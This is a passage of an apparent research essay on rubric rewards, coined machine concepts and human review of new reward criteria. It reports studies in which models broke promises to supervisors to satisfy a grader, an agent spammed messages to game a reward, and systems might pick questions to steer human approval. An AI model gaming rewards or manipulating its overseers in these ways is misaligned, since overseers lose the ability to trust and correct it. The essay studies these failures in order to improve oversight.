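A policy can exploit a judge without representing it, because training reinforces whatever scores well. Some models also act on beliefs about what their grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

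The researchers made two copies each of the early and late versions and trained them on invented documents with opposite messages. In one experiment, the first copy was taught that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the second was taught the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by using a certain tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The early version broke its promise 40% of the time when taught that the grader rewards completion, and 24% of the time when taught that the grader rewards honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

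The growing effect was mostly specific to the grader. When the documents described users and OpenAI's leadership as preferring different coding styles, the models' responses changed comparatively little over the run. They would probably have changed more if late versions simply absorbed the documents better. The increase in the grader's effect was clear on some coding tests and uncertain on others. In a separate open model, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

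These experiments involved coding graders, not rubrics, so they are only indirectly relevant here. Still, they suggest a limit on what a policy can learn from a new criterion. Suppose a rubric gains a rule against self-praise. One policy might learn to stop praising itself, while another might learn that this grader checks for self-praise. Both score the same during training, but they may behave differently in situations that appear ungraded. A policy that writes its own rubric has even less need to infer what the grader rewards.

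### Repairs and new targets

No rubric in these experiments gained criteria during training. Mahmoud and colleagues used static rubrics, as did CHERRL. Rubric Dropout varied which criteria counted but not their wording, and RubricArmor made all its revisions before training began. The results therefore show how a policy exploits written criteria, but they are only indirect evidence about systems that keep adding new ones.

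*RARE* provides more direct evidence from an experiment that split one training run into two branches. One kept the original rubric, and the other switched to a version revised in light of the latest answers. The branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after 5 steps and by 0.79 after 20. The branches shared a starting point and data order, so the revision caused the difference. Twenty steps are too few to tell whether the policy would later exploit the new criteria, since the declines under GPT-4o-mini began after about 200.

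Training can also narrow what a rubric rewards overall, even if each criterion is reasonable on its own. When Ding and colleagues trained a rubric writer on medical prompts without a reference rubric, its accuracy at choosing the better answer rose from 29% to 54% on safety questions but fell from 54% to 45% on following instructions. They think the rubrics had shifted towards the safety concerns that dominate medical data.

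Adding a criterion is most likely to help when the rubric omits a fault that somebody can describe and the judge can recognise, such as giving code instead of a survey or placing Paris in Asia. It helps much less when the judge misreads criteria, because the judge will misread the new one too. On science answers written before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of the criteria it checked, and GPT-OSS-120B 5.5%. If eight new criteria are as hard to judge as the old ones, GPT-4o-mini will wrongly credit about 1.6 of them per answer and GPT-OSS-120B about 0.4, even before the policy learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. A developer with a weak judge may therefore gain more by replacing it than by adding criteria.

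## Concepts without a human word, and old goals in a new vocabulary

Rubric criteria and the labels on internal features use words that people already had, but a capable system may also draw distinctions that no existing word captures. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, with the 37th move of their second game. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suspect that the move reflected a general pattern that human players had not thought of. They propose coining words for such machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack, so that people can use them in ordinary sentences.

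A coined word is useful only at the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply again, while "thing" applies to everything and conveys almost nothing. Hewitt and colleagues see the same problem in research on neural networks, where a complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to use and a list of its test scores is too coarse to predict what the network will do next.

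Hewitt and colleagues also think that familiar labels encourage mistakes. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. If an objective uses such a name, a reviewer can't approve the term just because it sounds right, but the name also gives little idea of what the term rewards.

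Some people expect larger models to end up with human concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the overlap between human and machine concepts grew while machines were catching up with people, but will probably shrink once machines can do things no person knows how to do. Others think that ordinary language can already describe anything, given enough words. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be true, but note that a paragraph-long description can't combine with other words as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

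### Training a new word

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added new words to a model and trained only those words' embeddings. They taught Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, words for seven properties, such as flattery and one-sentence answers. For each property, they used 700 questions, each with three answers that had the property. Every question ended with "Give me a … answer", with the new word in the gap. Training made these answers more probable relative to the model's usual ones.

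The researchers then measured how far the word moved the model towards the training answers:

gap closed = (score with new word − usual score) / (score of training answers − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, bringing Gemma's answers down to about two sentences.

A user can also ask Gemma what the new word means, although its training included no definitions. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the one-sentence word, Gemma included "lack" in its list. To test this synonym, they typed "Give me a lack answer" without the trained word. Gemma's answers fell to 15.8 sentences on average, which closes 65% of the gap. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." In Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

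Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models much as the trained word does, even though people would see the two as unrelated. The researchers also asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions about each word and had Gemini turn the replies into one long instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed. A figure above 100% means the answers had more of the property than the training answers did.

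| Property | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

This test, called plug-in evaluation, checks how a model behaves when it follows a description, whereas the usual tests of feature labels check only what a description predicts. But a description can pass for the wrong reason. The training examples for "wrong answers" were deliberately incorrect, but the description that closed 127% of the gap calls for random words, strings of characters, misspellings and refusals. Gibberish scores well because it isn't a correct answer, but a reader of the description would expect a broken chatbot rather than one that gives misleading answers.

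Training a model to produce a property also may not teach it to recognise that property. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports pilot tests on two small models. Words trained only through "Give me a … answer" failed in 11 of 12 cases when the model had to recognise the property in finished answers. Words trained on direct questions, such as which of two answers has more of the property, nearly always passed. An objective scores finished answers, so a coined term would need training on questions like these.

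In their main experiments, Africa and Holmes used a trained word to label unwanted behaviour during further training, then removed the word before release. On several tasks the behaviour became much rarer, but it returned when they put the word back. In nearly all their tests, none of about 1,040 typed prompts came close to reproducing the internal state that the word caused, even though the prompts included the model's own synonyms for it. A model's description of a term can therefore miss much of the term's effect, and deleting a term may not remove what the model learned with it.

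Most of these properties already have names, and for those a coined word adds little. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap in Mistral 7B, and plain English instructions closed 94.8%. For child-friendly answers, the new word closed 69.2% and the instructions closed 85.7%. When a prompt used both new words, the figure for child-friendliness fell to 23.4%.

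Hewitt and colleagues tested a trained word for answers that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference answer, a property with no everyday name. The word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for a prompt containing five examples. They did not compare the word with a plain description, so this is only modest evidence that people need a new word for the property. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) adds some support for the idea that trained words combine well. Its words for new skills worked together with skills absent from their training, and two other training methods did this less reliably.

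### Chess concepts that nobody named

Chess is a better test of whether people can learn a concept they have no word for. The program AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that it had developed many human concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players do not share.

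They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's internal state z. AlphaZero examines many possible continuations of a game, so the researchers compared the one it preferred with inferior ones. They looked for the simplest v that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(inferior)

at each step they compared. They then kept only concepts that another AI could learn from examples. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further filter removed 27.1% of the rest, because patterns in human games accounted for those concepts about as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games did. Under 2% of the original candidates remained.

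Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
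| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the opposing king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness later made it worthwhile to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. Schut and colleagues can describe each step, but they admit it isn't obvious what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept.

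The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think it less likely with such experienced players. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles would have helped settle it. The study is good evidence that some unfamiliar concepts can be taught, but with four people and about four puzzles per concept at each stage, it can't show how many.

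The study counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. That is a reasonable standard in chess, where winning games shows how strong a player is. A chatbot's objective has no equivalent to winning. People could learn to apply a new concept exactly as the system does and still have no reason to think the concept should be rewarded. And if only world champions can learn a concept, very few people are qualified to review it.

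### An old goal on a new map

New concepts can also disturb goals that a system already has. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a system whose goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the system finds a better model that lacks those things, its goal no longer has a clear meaning, and the system has an ontological crisis. For example, a goal about temperature may depend on the movement of atoms, but atoms are not basic objects in quantum physics.

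The proposed solution translates each state in the new model into probabilities for states in the old one. The value of a new state s is then

new value(s) = Σ P(old state t, given s) × old value(t)

In the paper's example, a robot believes it is in a corridor with four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The robot can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. A program searched for the translation between the four-cell and five-cell models that best allowed each to predict the movements and observations in the other. The table gives this translation and the new values for two possible goals.

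| Cell in new model | Matching cell in old model | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The robot's actual goal, old cell 4, survives the translation. But suppose its owner had wanted it in old cell 3 because there is a door two steps from the left-hand end. The door is at new cell 3, but the translated goal sends the robot to new cell 4. If the owner had instead chosen old cell 3 because it is one step from the right-hand end, new cell 4 would be correct. Both reasons led to the same cell in the old model, so the old goal contains no information about which one mattered.

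Exploring the corridor can't resolve this, because the robot could know every detail of the building and still not know why its owner chose the cell. The translation also depends partly on luck, since the search found several locally best answers and the paper reports the best of ten runs. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the robot's sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people usually want something to happen in the world, and the robot might learn to manipulate its inputs instead of making it happen.

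### When the parts of a concept come apart

Most changes of vocabulary are smaller than a move to a new physics. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Reward splintering for AI design* (2021) observes that a word such as "happiness" covers features that usually occur together, including a feeling, a smile and a willingness to say "I am happy". Model splintering happens when such features stop occurring together and the word no longer fits well. Concept extrapolation means extending the old concept to the new situation.

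Suppose an assistant earns a reward whenever a user clicks "I'm happy with that interaction". It later learns to detect smiles, which match the clicks almost perfectly in its training data. The reward could have been for clicks or for smiles, and at first the difference doesn't matter. Then one user smiles but leaves without clicking, while another clicks at random out of boredom.

The essay suggests measuring the problem by listing several rewards that fit the training data and comparing what the system could achieve under each. With wᵢ for the weight given to candidate Rᵢ, and V for the value the system expects to achieve, this amounts to

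splintering = Σ wᵢ × max V(Rᵢ) − max V(Σ wᵢ × Rᵢ)

If one policy is best for both clicks and smiles, the result is 0. Suppose instead that pursuing clicks alone scores 1 for clicks and 0.2 for smiles, pursuing smiles alone scores the reverse, and the best compromise scores 0.7 for each. With equal weights, the result is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the result is above some threshold, the system should become more cautious or ask people for more information.

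Some concepts have one obvious successor, but others have several. In AXRP's 2022 interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong gives temperature as an example. The old idea of a hot day led both to a precise quantity in physics and to the study of how heat feels. Someone who had set a goal of keeping people warm would need to say which of the two they meant.

### Recovering what people value

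Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when human feedback is enough to settle such questions. They assume that a person values an outcome by a weighted sum of features, which form the person's ontology:

true value = Σ weight × actual strength of the feature

feedback = Σ weight × strength the person believes the feature has

In one example, a child named Alice rates four stories. She gives −3 to a story with rule-breaking and a moral lesson, 1 to one with a non-linear plot and a moral lesson, 0 to a scary one with a moral lesson, and 4 to one with three units of non-linear plot and two of moral lessons. The second and fourth ratings imply weights of 2 for non-linear plots and −1 for moral lessons. The first and third then imply −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness, so four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any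 story made from these features.

The general condition is that the features of every possible outcome are a weighted sum of the features the person perceived in the rated examples. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback then determines the true value of every outcome. Prior knowledge can make up for missing examples. For example, if children who like scary stories are known to dislike moral lessons equally strongly, Alice's third rating is unnecessary.

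The condition fails when an evaluator overlooks a feature. Suppose an evaluator rates computer code and never notices a security vulnerability. The ratings are then consistent with any weight on vulnerabilities, including a positive one, and a system trained on them could learn to add vulnerabilities. If the evaluator instead gives 2 to valid code that looks safe and −3 to valid code with a vulnerability they notice, the weight on vulnerabilities must be −5. This holds even if the first piece of code also had a vulnerability, provided the developers know the evaluator missed it.

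The same algebra explains Armstrong's assistant. If clicks and smiles always occur together in the rated conversations, weights of 1 and 0 fit the ratings just as well as 0 and 1, or 3 and −2. Rating one conversation with a smile but no click would show which weights are right.

Lang and Forré show that developers can use a system's own vocabulary, without knowing a person's exact features, if two conditions hold. First, each human feature must be a weighted sum of the system's features, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. Second, the feedback must be varied enough to determine the value of every outcome in the system's vocabulary. A larger vocabulary makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. If outcomes can vary independently along 65,536 features, and nothing is known about the weights in advance, determining the value of every outcome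 takes at least 65,536 ratings.

In practice, they propose using a large language model's internal state as the system's vocabulary and simulating the person's beliefs by prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator. They call this simulation speculative, because a model may imitate what people write without its internal state matching what they believe. They ran no experiments. An exact translation is also a lot to expect from current models, given that the labelled features in Karne's study missed up to a third of sentences in Cyrillic Serbian.

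### Refuse the new concepts or accept them

A cautious developer could keep an objective in its original terms permanently, but the goal might still change. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes a toy system that earned rewards for images labelled "happy". At first, every such image showed a smiling face with the word "happy" written on it. Once the system could change the text, it produced unsmiling faces with the same caption. If the objective has no separate term for smiles, nobody can use it to describe what went wrong.

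Accepting new concepts has the opposite problem, because whoever translates the old goal into them partly decides what the goal was. Armstrong considers extending "all men are created equal" to votes for women a successful extrapolation, while acknowledging that it conflicts with what the men who wrote the phrase intended. Most people today would agree, but they are judging by the later values. Those men might have rejected the extension, so approval by the people who set a goal isn't a perfect test of a translation either.

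Refusing to let a system add concepts to its objective seems the worse general policy. A system that applies an old term in a new situation is already choosing what it means there, without anyone having compared the possible meanings. Developers can also use a new concept to improve a system's predictions without adding it to the reward. If the concept shows that an old term could mean two things, people can judge cases where the two meanings differ.

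This depends on who chooses the cases. *Reward splintering for AI design* warns that a system able to predict people's answers could pick the question that leads to the reward it prefers, and so get people to approve its own choice. The approval procedure should therefore have someone other than the system choose at least some of the questions. It also depends on people understanding the cases, which the chess study suggests may sometimes take both expertise and teaching.

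When people can't decide, the system could look for actions that do fairly well under every plausible translation. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, points out that this fails when two translations are exact opposites, as when one always favours a high bank balance and the other switches to favouring a low one after some future date. Armstrong would ignore a reversal that nothing in the person's behaviour supports, and that seems right for bank balances. If there is evidence for both readings, no action does well under both, and the system should not act on the matter until a person has decided.

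## What a review of new terms would have to do

Asking a person to approve new terms helps only if that person can tell a good term from a bad one. None of the systems covered so far has a person test and approve each new term before it affects training, so the review described here is a proposal, although researchers have tried most of its parts separately. It has one test for each of five failures seen in the earlier experiments.

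| Question for the reviewer | Failure it should catch | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the description predict what the term does on new cases? | A term that means something else in practice | Fidelity tests of feature labels |
| Does the term add anything to the existing ones? | Duplicates and accidental patterns | Comparing predictions with and without a feature |
| Which verdicts does it change? | A reasonable term with a harmful weight | Recalculating the Arena leaderboard after reversing votes on refusals |
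| Do the people affected endorse it as a goal? | A term that predicts choices but does not deserve a reward | Letting people affirm or remove inferences about their tastes |
| Does a trial run improve quality, as measured outside the training loop? | A term that the policy learns to exploit | Splitting a run into branches with old and revised rubrics |

### One criterion through five tests

The chest-pain rubric has weights of 5 (ambulance), 3 (duration of the pain) and −2 (unprompted dose). Suppose a language model compares two answers and proposes a fourth criterion, "acknowledges that the patient may be frightened", with weight 4. The results in this example are invented.

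To check the description, reviewers collect 200 answers that were not used to write the criterion, including near misses such as an answer that apologises for a slow reply. People mark the answers that acknowledge fear, and the judge marks them separately. If the judge credits 80 answers and people agree about 60 of those, a quarter of the credit is going to something other than acknowledging fear. The 20 disputed answers may show that the judge accepts any apology. Reviewers can then reword the criterion, but they need fresh answers to test the new wording.

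*ValiAssist* (2026) describes a tool that makes this kind of check easier for programming instructors validating feedback from a language model. In an early study, instructors hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they could not verify that it would work on other cases. The finished tool highlights the text that matched each condition and lets the instructor add examples to correct the matching.

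A criterion can work as described and still be redundant. To check, reviewers would take pairs of answers that people have already chosen between and predict those choices from the existing criteria and the answers' length. They would then repeat the prediction with the new criterion included, such as whether an answer acknowledges fear. If accuracy on held-out pairs rises from 70% to 74%, the criterion adds information. If it stays at 70%, the criterion probably repeats something the rubric already rewards. This test suits common properties. If only one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous dose, a rule against such doses would barely change the average, so reviewers should judge that rule on answers that contain the fault.

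Reviewers need to check a new criterion's weight separately from its wording. Answer A only tells the patient to call an ambulance. Answer B asks how long the pain has lasted and acknowledges the patient's fear, but never mentions an ambulance. A leads 5 to 3 under the old rubric. The new rubric adds a criterion worth 4 points that only B meets, which puts B ahead 7 to 5. A criterion that only the trailing answer meets reverses the order whenever its weight exceeds the gap, which here is 2 points, so the reviewers cut the weight to 1. They could not have found this problem by reading the criterion, because hardly anyone would object to its wording.

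Patients, their families and emergency doctors then see pairs like this one and say which answer should win. Asking them whether a chatbot should be kind would settle very little, because nearly everyone would agree. Their approval can't replace the earlier checks, since people in the film study preferred profiles that predicted their choices no better than the alternatives. Suppose the patients, families and doctors accept the criterion at weight 1, provided it never outweighs the ambulance.

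For the trial run, developers train two copies of the policy for 200 steps, one with the criterion and one without. Doctors who have not seen the rubric grade both copies' answers to new questions. Suppose acknowledgements of fear rise from 30% to 95% with the criterion, ambulance advice falls from 92% to 90%, and the doctors rate the two copies equally. The developers then leave the criterion out, although it passed the other tests, because it changed the answers without improving them.

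The graders should also look at questions that have nothing to do with chest pain. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent in certain phases of the game, and learned to send duplicates. It also started writing duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A policy rewarded for comforting patients might similarly start comforting people who ask for a pharmacy's opening hours.

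Trial runs require too much grading to repeat for every criterion. Detecting a fall from 92% to 90% with 80% probability takes about 3,200 graded answers from each copy. Developers could test 64 criteria in one trial and, if quality fell, find the harmful one in six more trials by halving the batch each time. Criteria that do harm only in combination would take longer to find.

### The workload

Suppose a developer trains on 1,500 prompts for three passes, and a model adds eight criteria per prompt on each pass. That makes 36,000 criteria, fewer than half as many as OnlineRubrics added. Reading them at one minute each would take 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $60,000, twice what Yan and colleagues spent on training. A minute is enough to read a criterion alongside two answers, but not to run any of the five tests.

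Reading a random sample of 300 takes only five hours. If 1% of all the criteria are bad, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample therefore lets the developer conclude, with 95% confidence, that no more than about 1% are bad. That could still be 360 bad criteria. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take a clean sample of about 3,000, or 50 hours of reading.

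These limits assume that reviewers recognise every bad criterion in the sample. If they catch only seven in ten, the limit for a clean sample of 300 rises from 1% to 1.4%. A percentage also doesn't show how harmful each bad criterion is. Most of the 360 might reward harmless padding while one rewards a fatal dose, and a sample of 300 has less than a 1% chance of including it.

People could instead read only the new terms that change many verdicts or serious ones. Eight answers to a prompt form 28 pairs, and a program can count how many pairs each new criterion reverses the order of. It could flag any criterion that reverses more than three pairs or ranks an answer without emergency advice above one that has it. If it flagged 4% of the criteria, people would have 1,440 to examine, which would take 240 hours at ten minutes each.

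| Approach | Criteria that people read | Hours | What could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, one minute each | 36,000 | 600 | Faults that a quick reading misses |
| Random sample, one minute each | 300 | 5 | About 360 bad criteria, even if the sample is clean |
| Flagged criteria at ten minutes each, plus a random sample of the rest | 1,740 | 245 | Bad criteria that the program does not flag |

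The last approach looks best, because it gives people time to think about the criteria that could do the most damage. But the program can only count reversals among the answers it has. If none of today's eight answers acknowledges fear, the new criterion reverses nothing and isn't flagged. It starts to matter once the policy learns to meet it, so the program has to repeat the count as training goes on. Somebody also has to decide what counts as grave, and that choice determines much of what reviewers see.

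### Who can judge a term

Expertise alone does not seem to be enough. Yan and colleagues used two methods to generate hypotheses about how their Diplomacy agent had changed during training, such as "adopts an imperial persona with royal titles". In one, language models summarised the games and suggested patterns. The other based hypotheses on features from a sparse autoencoder, either singly or in groups with similar labels. Three developers who built the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing where each came from. They judged whether each was helpful and easy for them to apply to new examples.

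The researchers then gave a language model two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came first. They counted how many hypotheses helped it answer.

| Source of the hypotheses | Experts' "helpful" ratings | Experts' "easy to apply" ratings | Hypotheses that helped the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 |
| Groups of features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 |
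| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 |

The experts gave their highest ratings to the source that did worst on the task. The counts for summaries and single features may be too high, because the examples Yan and colleagues list for those two sources are not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

In a second study, 32 people tried the same kind of task. Seven of 12 hypotheses from grouped features improved their accuracy, and so did one of six from summaries. The best raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, while one about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several excerpts contained no foreign language. With about 15 responses per hypothesis, the individual figures are rough. The short excerpts also disadvantaged the summaries, which described patterns that develop over a whole game. Even so, a reviewer's opinion that a term is clear and useful is weak evidence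 that it is. Reviewers should have to apply the term to new cases, and somebody should score the results.

Reviewers also change their minds as they work. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for checking a language model's output and turns them into automatic tests. Nine practitioners used it on a model that picked out well-known people and organisations from tweets. As they graded outputs, five of them wanted to add criteria for faults they had not expected and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift.

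Two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they considered acceptable, to stay consistent with their earlier grades. Two others agreed that the output should contain no hashtags but meant different things by it. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while the other wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automatic test, which looked for the symbol and so matched only one participant's intention.

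This kind of drift can be learning, but it can also be a reaction to whichever outputs people happen to see. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this question about criteria from domain experts, lay users and language models. Some themes appeared less often in people's criteria once those people were looking at outputs, possibly because the examples had narrowed their attention. Lay users emphasised clarity, format and tone, and put less emphasis on technical correctness. A panel of patients might therefore welcome the criterion about fear without noticing that the winning answer doesn't mention the ambulance.

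A review can allow for drift in reviewers' standards by having them read some answers before they approve anything. It can also show them 20 of their earliest cases again at the end. If they reverse five of those decisions, they should recheck the rest of the early ones. When reviewers settle on a new reading of an old criterion, they should record it as a new version, even if the words stay the same.

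A little human selection may still help a lot. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with an automatic system on 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. For EvalGen, they chose the criteria themselves and supplied 16 graded outputs. EvalGen's four tests caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while the automatic system's nine tests caught 49%, and both wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a set of medical records, the two systems caught the same share of bad outputs.

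Because the workload is so large, developers will be tempted to use language models as reviewers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. These proposals are longer and more complicated than a rubric criterion, but judging either means predicting what will turn out to be useful. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, a model had to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred. Anthropic's Fable 5 picked correctly 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as guessing, though those two were among the best on general tests of AI agents. Newer models did no better in a November rerun, reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026). Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

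The researchers' 77% applies only to clear cases. Ten of them scored 135 proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Their preferences matched those of colleagues outside the pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from such confident judgements, and kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five. A review that counts every expert opinion equally may therefore include many that are close to chance. Asking reviewers how confident they are and sending uncertain cases to someone else takes little effort.

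Some of the mistakes the models made in judging proposals would carry over to reviewing criteria. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, although they were instructed not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A model reviewer could approve a criterion because it closely fits the patient's question, without checking whether rewarding it would improve the answers.

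A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither side had enough time or resources for a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The paper's schedule of 150 minutes for 15 proposals supports this. Four people examined each proposal, so each took 40 minutes of expert time. At that rate, examining the 1,440 flagged criteria would take 960 hours instead of 240.

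Models do much better when there is a clear measure of success. In work Anthropic published in August 2026, AI agents developed methods for reducing ten well-defined alignment failures, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design experiments for a fixed research problem whose result is scored. It found that frontier models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

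The five tests divide the same way. Models can generate near misses, measure how much a criterion adds and count the pairs it reverses, because people can check the results. People affected by the system should decide whether a term is a worthy goal. Experts in the subject should grade the trial run, which means doctors for the chest-pain criterion.

### Procedures that already exist

The closest working example of reviewed self-modification involves changes to code rather than objectives. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites the software around its language model, including its tools, prompts and core program. One copy, called Hope, has run since February 2026. By 6 August it had submitted 1,522 edits for review, about nine a day, and its reviewers had recently been blocking 63.5% of them.

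Ouroboros has a written constitution whose first five principles the agent may not delete or demote. These principles preserve the operator's power to shut the agent down or replace it. They also require a review of every self-modification, so the agent can't remove that requirement. The agent can't control the emergency stop or the spending limit.

An objective could also have a protected core, but the core would have to protect a criterion's share of the total weight as well as its wording. In the chest-pain rubric, the ambulance criterion has 5 of the 8 positive points. If a developer wants it to always keep at least half of the positive points, new criteria can add at most 2 points in total. Then, apart from deductions, no answer that omits the ambulance can outscore one that includes it.

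Ouroboros also prevents an edit from changing between approval and use. A program computes a short code, called a fingerprint, from the edit's exact text before the review and again before adopting the edit. Any difference between the two fingerprints cancels the approval. For a rubric criterion, the fingerprint should cover the judge model and its instructions as well as the criterion's wording and weight.

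The reviewers in Ouroboros are language models, and Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers can share the agent's blind spots. The reviewers block a high proportion of edits, so the review is more than a formality, but that rate doesn't show whether they blocked the right edits or how many bad ones they let through.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) addresses disagreement between people. It proposes that citizens help write and revise the constitution of a national AI model, with Denmark as the example. Each provision would list its sources and be marked as settled, contested or underdetermined. A settled provision has no serious opposition. A contested one has a main version and at least one minority version, with a record of who supports each. An underdetermined one deliberately leaves the matter open until somebody uses the model in a particular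 setting, as when different countries' laws conflict.

A disagreement counts as contested only if it survives informed discussion, belongs to a group and not just to individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. Suppose patients want the chatbot to acknowledge fear, and emergency doctors want it to give only instructions. If the doctors think comforting words delay the call for an ambulance, a study could settle the matter. If both groups accept the same facts and still disagree, reviewers should record both positions. Otherwise a single approved criterion would look like a consensus, and nobody could later tell whether the same group was always overruled.

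This procedure has run only in a simulation. The constitution stayed stable when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three quarters of the seats on the deliberating committee. Stability therefore depends heavily on who chooses the committee.

US medical-device law lets regulators approve some changes in advance. Since the end of 2022, it has explicitly let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. For AI software, the agency's guidance calls for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those modifications without a new application if it follows the plan. The modifications should not change the device's intended use.

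A similar plan for rubrics could allow new criteria about layout and tone if their combined weight is at most 1 and they don't reverse any pair involving emergency advice. A person would review everything else. This would remove many routine decisions, but the plan would have to include a check that each criterion belongs to its category. "Is concise" looks like a matter of style, yet it could reward an answer for leaving out a warning. A plan also can't cover concepts nobody has thought of yet, so unfamiliar terms would still need a full review.

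### After approval

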